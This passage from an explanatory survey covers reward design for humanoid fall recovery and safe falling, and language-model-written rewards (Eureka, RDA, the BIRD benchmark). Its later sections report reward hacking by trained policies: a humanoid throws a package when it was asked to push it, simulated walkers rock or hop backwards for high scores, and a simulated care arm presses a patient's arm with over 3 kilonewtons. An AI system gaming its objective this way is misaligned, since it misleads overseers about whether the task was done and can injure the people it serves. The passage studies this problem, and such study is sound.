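Spraggett uses the threshold because the pitch term might impede exploration. If the term applied at every height, a robot sitting with a straight back at h = 0.3 would earn 1 for posture and only 0.007 for height. To stand up, it would have to lean forward, and at 45 degrees its posture reward would drop to 0.002. Sitting would be a local optimum, because the robot would lose almost 1 per step by leaning and gain almost nothing for height until it was most of the way up.

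The threshold may not remove this trap completely. A person sitting on the floor with a straight back has their head at about half their standing height. A robot with similar proportions would pass the threshold while sitting and earn about 1.08 per step, more than half of the 2 it would earn for standing.

The height reward is also nearly flat close to the ground. Raising the head from 0.1 to 0.4 adds less than 0.03 per step, while a robot lying still collects up to 0.15 from small terms that reward slow joints and steady commands. Near the ground, the robot can therefore lose more by moving than it gains by lifting its head. The policy has to reach a much higher position through exploration before the height reward becomes useful, and the widely varied starting poses probably help.

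Rewarding upward movement gives a stronger signal from the start. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree H1-2, a larger humanoid than the G1. The robot receives a reward proportional to its upward speed until its centre of mass reaches standing height, and a penalty proportional to the square of its downward speed at any height.

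On their own, these two terms would reward bobbing up and down. If both have a weight of 1, rising by half a metre earns 0.5, and sinking back steadily over two seconds incurs a penalty of only 0.125. A robot could repeat this cycle for a net reward of 0.375 each time, like the bicycle that earned reward by riding in circles. The H1-2 learned to stand up anyway, presumably because it is also rewarded for being at full height and keeping its balance there.

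Poddar and colleagues measure balance with the *capture point*, the spot where a moving robot would have to place its foot to come to a stop:

capture point = position of the centre of mass + speed / √(g / height)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the position is the point on the floor directly below the centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moves forward at 0.2 metres per second, the capture point is 6 centimetres ahead of that position. At 0.6 metres per second, it is 18 centimetres ahead. If the robot's toes reach 12 centimetres forward, it can stop without a step in the first case but not in the second. If the torso was vertical, an upright term would give both cases the same score. The capture-point reward drops when the point moves outside the area covered by the feet, so it can signal a fall before the torso tilts.

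### What the robots learned to do

In simulation, the H1-2 recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 trials and took five seconds on average. The success rate equals the share of episodes that ran to the time limit, so it may reflect how often the robot avoided getting stuck on the ground more than how well it stood. The real robot stood up in all 10 trials, from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions. In three trials, its joints then began to vibrate rapidly, and the researchers intervened for safety.

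The simulated H1-2 also learned to respond differently to pushes of different strengths. It absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 newtons mainly with its ankles, used its hips for 100 to 200 newtons, and took a step for 200 to 300. With stronger pushes, it braced itself with its hands and then got back up. Nothing in the reward ties a response to a particular force. But the robot is rewarded for supporting itself on its hands and elbows at suitable heights, so the designers had already suggested part of the recovery.

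Poddar and colleagues trained another policy without the capture-point reward, the extra balance information for the critic or the gradual training schedule. With this policy, the robot never got up off the ground. Because they removed all three at once, the result does not show whether the capture-point reward was essential. The schedule alone may have made a large difference, since it let the robot begin training with ten times its real torque limit.

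Researchers often give robots extra freedom of this kind early in training. Huang and colleagues used an upward force, and also allowed large actions at first before reducing the limit. Xialin He and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, with hardly any penalties for speed or effort, a simulated G1 learned to get up in less than a second. That would have been dangerous on a real robot, so they slowed the movement to eight seconds and trained a second policy to track it under strict penalties.

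The real G1 then got up on six kinds of ground, including a grassy slope and snow. Its manufacturer's hand-designed routine worked only when the robot lay on its back on flat ground. However, He and colleagues decided themselves, rather than leaving it to the search, that a robot lying face down should first roll onto its back, and they trained one policy for rolling over and another for getting up.

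Spraggett's results show that training on one robot can help another. NUGUS, the tallest of the seven robots, could not learn to get up when trained alone. A policy trained on several robots raised its success rate by 61 percentage points. That policy succeeded in more than 58% of attempts on every robot and in more than 80% on four of them. Policies did much worse on robots that were not included in their training. When Spraggett left one robot out of training and tested the policy on it, the policy succeeded in 72% of attempts for one robot and between 17% and 42% for the other six. A better choice of training robots raised the 72% to 86%. All of these tests were in simulation.

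In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and Hafner (2022) trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without a simulator. The robot started on its back and learned from its own movements. The program, Dreamer, learns a model that predicts what will happen after each action and uses these predictions for extra practice. After one hour, the robot could roll over, stand up and walk, and nobody had reset it between attempts. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand the pushes or to roll over quickly and stand up again.

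For comparison, the skating policy needed about 1.9 years of simulated practice. The tasks are very different, but the A1 shows that a robot can sometimes learn to recover from falls without a simulator. The A1 is low and has four legs, so it can withstand many clumsy attempts. A humanoid that fell from standing height on every attempt might break before learning much.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* questions whether rewards alone can produce more complicated whole-body movements. It argues that humanoids trained this way tend to rely on their legs, and that getting them to use their arms, torso and knees takes a great deal of reward shaping. Its 90-centimetre robot first learns to climb and vault from recorded motion, then learns from reward when to use each skill. The hand support in the H1-2's recovery fits this argument, because the designers rewarded it directly.

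### Learning to fall with less damage

A fall penalty can teach a robot to avoid falling, but not how to fall safely, because once a fall is certain, the penalty is the same however the robot falls. If the episode ends when the torso touches the ground, nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward either. To learn a safer fall, the robot needs a penalty that depends on how it lands.

The H1-2's penalty for downward speed favours a slow descent because it grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the robot's centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres. At a steady 2 metres per second, the drop takes 0.3 seconds and the penalty is 2² × 0.3 = 1.2 at a weight of 1. If the robot bends its knees and sinks steadily over a full second, the penalty is 0.36. During training, the researchers pushed the robot over again after it had stood up, so it practised both the fall and the recovery. A hard torso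 impact ended the episode but a soft one did not, so the robot could go down gently.

How quickly the robot stops also matters. A 35-kilogram block dropped from 0.6 metres hits the floor at about 3.4 metres per second. Stopping it in 0.02 seconds takes an average force of about 6,000 newtons on top of its weight, and stopping it in 0.2 seconds takes about 600. *SafeFall* (2025) reports that its policy learned to make the impact last longer and to spread the force over several points of contact.

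A reward that only reduces impact force may protect the wrong part. For example, a hypothetical robot might land on its hip with 3,000 newtons of force or on its wrist with 1,500. If the hip can withstand 5,000 newtons and the wrist only 1,000, landing on the hip is safer. *SafeFall* therefore uses a reward that accounts for more than external impacts, and its policy protects the fragile components. The researchers tested it on a real full-size humanoid that fell backwards, sideways and forwards off a step. They also used a rope to make the robot fall while it was running at 3 metres per second.

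Researchers disagree about whether robots should copy human falls. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that people are a poor model in some respects. Human soft tissue absorbs impacts and heals, whereas a robot's rigid metal parts do neither. People may also sacrifice an arm to protect their head, but a robot with a broken wrist has to stop work for repairs. In the paper, the robot therefore explores many ways of falling and receives rewards for those that do the least damage to its body.

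In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) combine a small number of human examples with reinforcement learning. Their real G1 turned a sudden loss of balance into a fall onto its side, used an arm to soften the landing and then stood up. They report lower impact forces and consistently quick recovery. But this fall puts load on an arm, a part that a robot may not be able to do without. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much load the G1's arm can take, which a measurement of total force does not show.

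If the reward for avoiding damage outweighs the reward for walking, the best policy is to lie down gently and stay there. *SafeFall* avoids this by separating the two goals. A small neural network monitors the robot and estimates whether a fall has become unavoidable, and the protective policy takes control only then. The walking policy can't earn reward by falling carefully, but the robot now depends on the network's prediction. A false alarm makes it drop when it could have recovered, and a late alarm leaves little time to prepare for the impact. Xu and colleagues use one policy for keeping balance, falling and getting up, so they don't need a separate switch, but the reward has to set the right balance between trying to stay upright and accepting a softer fall.

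## From 2023: rewards written by language models

Adjusting a reward with many terms by hand takes repeated training runs. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of this work. These are programs, such as GPT-4, that produce text and code from written instructions.

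### How the loop works

The language model takes over the designer's part and never controls the robot itself:

1. A person describes the task and lists the measurements that the reward may use, such as the robot's speed and height.
2. The language model writes the reward as a short program.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on this reward in simulation.
4. A separate program tests the policy and reports the results as text.
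5. The language model revises the reward, and the process repeats from step 3.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, used GPT-4 in this way to make ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, run straight ahead as fast as possible. GPT-4's first reward was

reward = forward speed + upright + (1 − |sideways speed|) + (1 − |turning rate|)

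The upright term depends on the body's height, not its tilt, despite the name. It is 1 when the body is at least half a metre above the ground and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands still earns 3 per step because the last three terms are all 1, which is equivalent to an alive bonus of 3. Running at 2 metres per second raises the total only to 5.

To succeed in a trial, the robot had to stay above 2 metres per second after the first 0.8 seconds, without falling or drifting more than 2 metres sideways. It succeeded in 10% of trials, and Song and colleagues concluded that it was favouring balance over speed. After receiving the test results, GPT-4 doubled the weight on forward speed and added a term that discouraged large motor commands, which raised success to 90%. In the next draft, it doubled the penalty for sideways and vertical movement, and success reached 98%. With a human-written reward,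 the robot succeeded in 95% of trials.

On six of the nine tasks in the study, GPT-4's first draft of the reward never led to success. After at most five revisions, success rates were between 85% and 100%, and on eight tasks they matched or exceeded those of the human-written reward. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot handle qualities that are hard to measure automatically, such as gait. GPT-4 received averages such as speed and body height, which don't show whether the robot ran gracefully or scrambled.

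### Eureka and the human-written rewards

Eureka appeared a month later, in October 2023, and many later systems build on it. It gives GPT-4 the simulator's code for the task, without any existing reward, and GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness, the designer's measure of success. It then prompts GPT-4 for 16 variations on that reward. A run lasts five rounds and tries 80 rewards in total.

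Writing several rewards at once helps because their quality varies widely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates one round in which eight rewards for pressing a button produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%.

A fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a reward needs changing. Each reward program therefore reports its terms separately, and Eureka gives GPT-4 their values, recorded at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues call this feedback reward reflection. If a walking robot's posture term stays at its maximum throughout training while its speed term stays near zero, GPT-4 can reduce the weight on posture, change the formula for speed or add a new term.

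Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 simulated robots. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already written rewards for these tasks. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in their detailed results they describe Eureka as equal or better on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is the same percentage.

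The learning settings favoured the human rewards, because other people had already tuned them for those rewards. But each Eureka run selected the best of 80 rewards using the same fitness measure that decided the comparison, while the human reward was a single fixed program. The human reward's designers may also have cared about qualities that the fitness measure doesn't capture. The result is good evidence that this search finds rewards with higher scores, but much weaker evidence that the robots moved better.

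Later systems change parts of the loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a version that trains each policy only briefly, diagnoses how it failed and sends the diagnosis back to the language model. Only the final reward is used for full training. *MAPL* (2026), which deals with legged robots, argues that earlier methods still need repeated revision and extensive manual tuning, partly because language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values. Its language model instead compares pairs of attempts, and a scoring model learns from those choices, much as earlier reward models learned from people's choices.

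### A language model's reward for staying upright

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) describes in detail a balance reward that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot has to stay near its starting point for 500 steps while sideways pushes of 150 to 400 newtons hit it every 75 steps. It succeeds if it doesn't fall and its average distance from the starting point is below 10 centimetres.

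The reward has 14 terms. Three of them depend on u, the cosine of the body's tilt:

4u + 10 × max(0, u − 0.8)² − 20 × max(0, 0.65 − u)²

At 60 degrees, u is 0.5, so the middle term is 0 and the total is 2 − 20 × 0.15² = 1.55.

| Tilt | Total of the three terms | Loss compared with vertical |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.40 | 0 |
| 20° | 3.95 | 0.45 |
| 45° | 2.83 | 1.57 |
| 60° | 1.55 | 2.85 |
| 70° | −0.53 | 4.93 |

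These terms let the robot lean when that helps it return to its starting point. A 20-degree lean lowers the reward by 0.45 per step, while standing 10 centimetres from the starting point lowers it by about 3.5 per step through two of the position terms.

The reward also includes a survival bonus of 0.3 per step and a penalty of 20 for falling, defined as tilting past about 73 degrees. Together they make up only about 8% of what a robot standing upright at its starting point loses by falling. Such a robot receives about 11 per step, before penalties for movement and effort. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, that adds up to about 370 if it continues indefinitely, and a fall ends it. The survival bonus accounts for 10 of the 370, and the fall penalty adds another 20 to the loss.

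The survival bonus and the penalty for falling matter more when the robot is about to topple. From about 68 degrees, the three tilt terms add up to a negative number, so ending the episode could increase the total reward. If the robot hung at 70 degrees indefinitely, these terms would give a discounted total of about −18, compared with 0 for falling immediately. The penalty of 20 makes falling the worse choice, and the survival bonus widens the difference. Other terms may already be large enough to prevent the problem, so the language model may have included the bonus and penalty only because human designers usually do.

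Claude wrote both the reward and the list of measurements that the policy receives, and revised them over 30 rounds. An early version reduced the reward for position when the robot was not upright, so a tilted robot gained little reward by returning to its starting point. A later version removed this condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. That version also gave the policy new measurements of the robot's position, so the changed reward may explain only part of the gain.

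The 55% also somewhat overstates performance, because Jaswal and colleagues picked the best of 30 candidates based on three training runs each. When they trained ten new policies with the winning version, average success was 48%. That is still far better than the 21.5% average for 30 versions that the language model wrote independently, without feedback.

### A model that watches the robot

A success rate can hide how a robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. With a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead, but the success measure recorded only where the package ended up.

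The RDA system uses GPT-5, a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards, each with one part per subtask. After training, GPT-5 examines recordings of the policy, gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

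In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5 and described the hand contact as weak. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 1 and the other 0, the robot earns nothing for forward movement, whereas multiplying by the average would have given it half the reward.

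The table shows results for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Alignment measures how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

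On the humanoid tasks, RDA therefore improved on Eureka only in how the robot did the task. Lee and colleagues also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time on two tasks. Analysing the recordings raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while dividing the task into subtasks mainly improved success.

This evidence is weaker because another language model, GPT-4.1, rated the alignment from videos. GPT-4.1 may miss the same things as GPT-5, and RDA would then score well partly because the two models judge similarly. Both models also have only the camera's view, as did the people fooled by the robot hand.

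Multiplying rewards can also block learning, as it may have done for the Go1. Lee and colleagues report a related problem in a basketball task, where rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Papers on these systems use different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to correct this. The researchers rebuilt the published methods within one program and compared six of them: Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and CARD. They used up to 21 simulated tasks, including robot-arm manipulation, patient care, and humanoid walking and crawling.

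Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward and judged the recordings for RDA. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained only four by design. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines promising ones, performed best on every set of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, using Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped:

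- Keep the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, which may not be the last version.
- Summarise the test results before giving them to the language model.
- Rank rewards by whether the policy completed the task.
- Show the language model the last four turns of its work.

The other 26 included tips on writing rewards, repeated judging of the same behaviour, and feedback on each reward term, which is the idea behind Eureka's reward reflection. Some of these may still help, because nine tasks are too few to detect a small effect and results varied between tasks. But the researchers' own proposals mostly failed too, so a plausible reason for adding a feature is a poor guide to whether it works.

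Revising a reward also mattered less than one might expect from the Go1 results. In a separate test on ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka had 16 attempts at writing a reward. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as spreading them over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on three harder tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

The revised rewards did not become more like the hand-written reference reward supplied with the task, and similarity to it hardly predicted a policy's score. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that the best reward may differ from the fitness function.

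### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

Two BIRD researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each clip. They judged how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done.

The completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's scores on the robot-arm tasks, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid tasks, which came from HumanoidBench.

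HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking multiplies scores for posture, forward speed and low effort. Its reward for crawling is similar but favours keeping the body low inside a tunnel. Of 67 learned policies for these two tasks, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, including some that made the robot flail its limbs.

The researchers also wrote two movements by hand to check whether the learning procedure was at fault. One humanoid hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. The rewards themselves therefore allow high scores without proper walking or crawling.

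A rough calculation suggests how rocking can earn a high reward. Suppose the speed factor has the same form as in the DeepMind Control Suite's two-legged walker, (1 + 5 × speed score) / 6, and posture and effort are perfect. A robot that moves forward at the target speed half the time and backwards the other half then averages (1 + 1/6) / 2 = 0.58 per step. Over 1,000 steps its reward totals 583, or 83% of the 700 that HumanoidBench counts as success.

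BIRD's own score for walking is the average forward speed. This would be close to zero for rocking, but it would not detect backward hopping if the robot still travelled in the right direction. Every method that ranked rewards by a score on these tasks used the reference reward instead, so the search itself had no protection against either movement.

The most harmful example came from a simulated robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this force is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences, so in this case a better measure already existed.

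Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew its purpose. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). All the behaviour was simulated. The humanoid finding is more robust than these limits suggest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in every one. It still covers only two tasks and nine high-scoring policies, so it does not show how often language models write rewards that go wrong in this way.

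### Better search and better feedback

The BIRD researchers hypothesise that language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Their reasoning resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable learners often exploited flawed rewards more. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites that finding, and extends the idea of a proxy beyond the reward to evaluation statistics and other parts of a humanoid's training. The score used to rank candidate rewards in a search is also a proxy.

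Suppose 1 in 20 candidate rewards leads to an unnatural movement that scores higher than any natural one. A search that tries 8 rewards has a 34% chance of finding at least one of these, and a search that tries 40 has an 87% chance. If the search ranks rewards only by score, it will select an unnatural movement whenever it finds one. A wider search is therefore more likely to produce an unnatural movement, even though the individual rewards are no worse.

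RDA's results suggest that the opposite can happen when the ranking takes into account how the robot moves. On two tasks, increasing the number of rewards per round from 1 to 8 raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 20% to 100%. On the package task, the policy was already delivering the package reliably in an early round, when its alignment was 0.30, and further rounds raised alignment to 0.68.

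These findings are compatible with the hypothesis, which applies only when neither the objective nor the feedback includes naturalness. But visual feedback did not solve the problem in BIRD, where no method, including RDA, was consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks. One likely reason is that task descriptions often state only the result, whereas Lee and colleagues told the humanoid how to move the package. A judge that checks only whether the robot reached its goal will not penalise unnatural movement, such as hopping backwards.

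The quality of the judge also limits how much feedback can help. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as on other policies. Human ratings differed by about 0.23 whatever the policy's score. Flaws in the benchmark score could explain part of the model's difference, but if the model is less accurate on high-scoring policies, it will struggle to choose between the best candidates. Some of its clips also came from camera angles that hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when people looked at them.

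The hypothesis is convincing for searches that rank rewards by a score alone, but nobody has tested it directly. The BIRD researchers did not vary the language model, and Lee and colleagues used a model instead of people to measure alignment. For walking and posture, better feedback has a good chance of narrowing the gap, because two people watching short clips easily recognised a bad gait. Video is much less useful for judging how hard a robot presses on somebody's arm. The judge needs a measurement of the force, which a designer can also use to limit the force during training.
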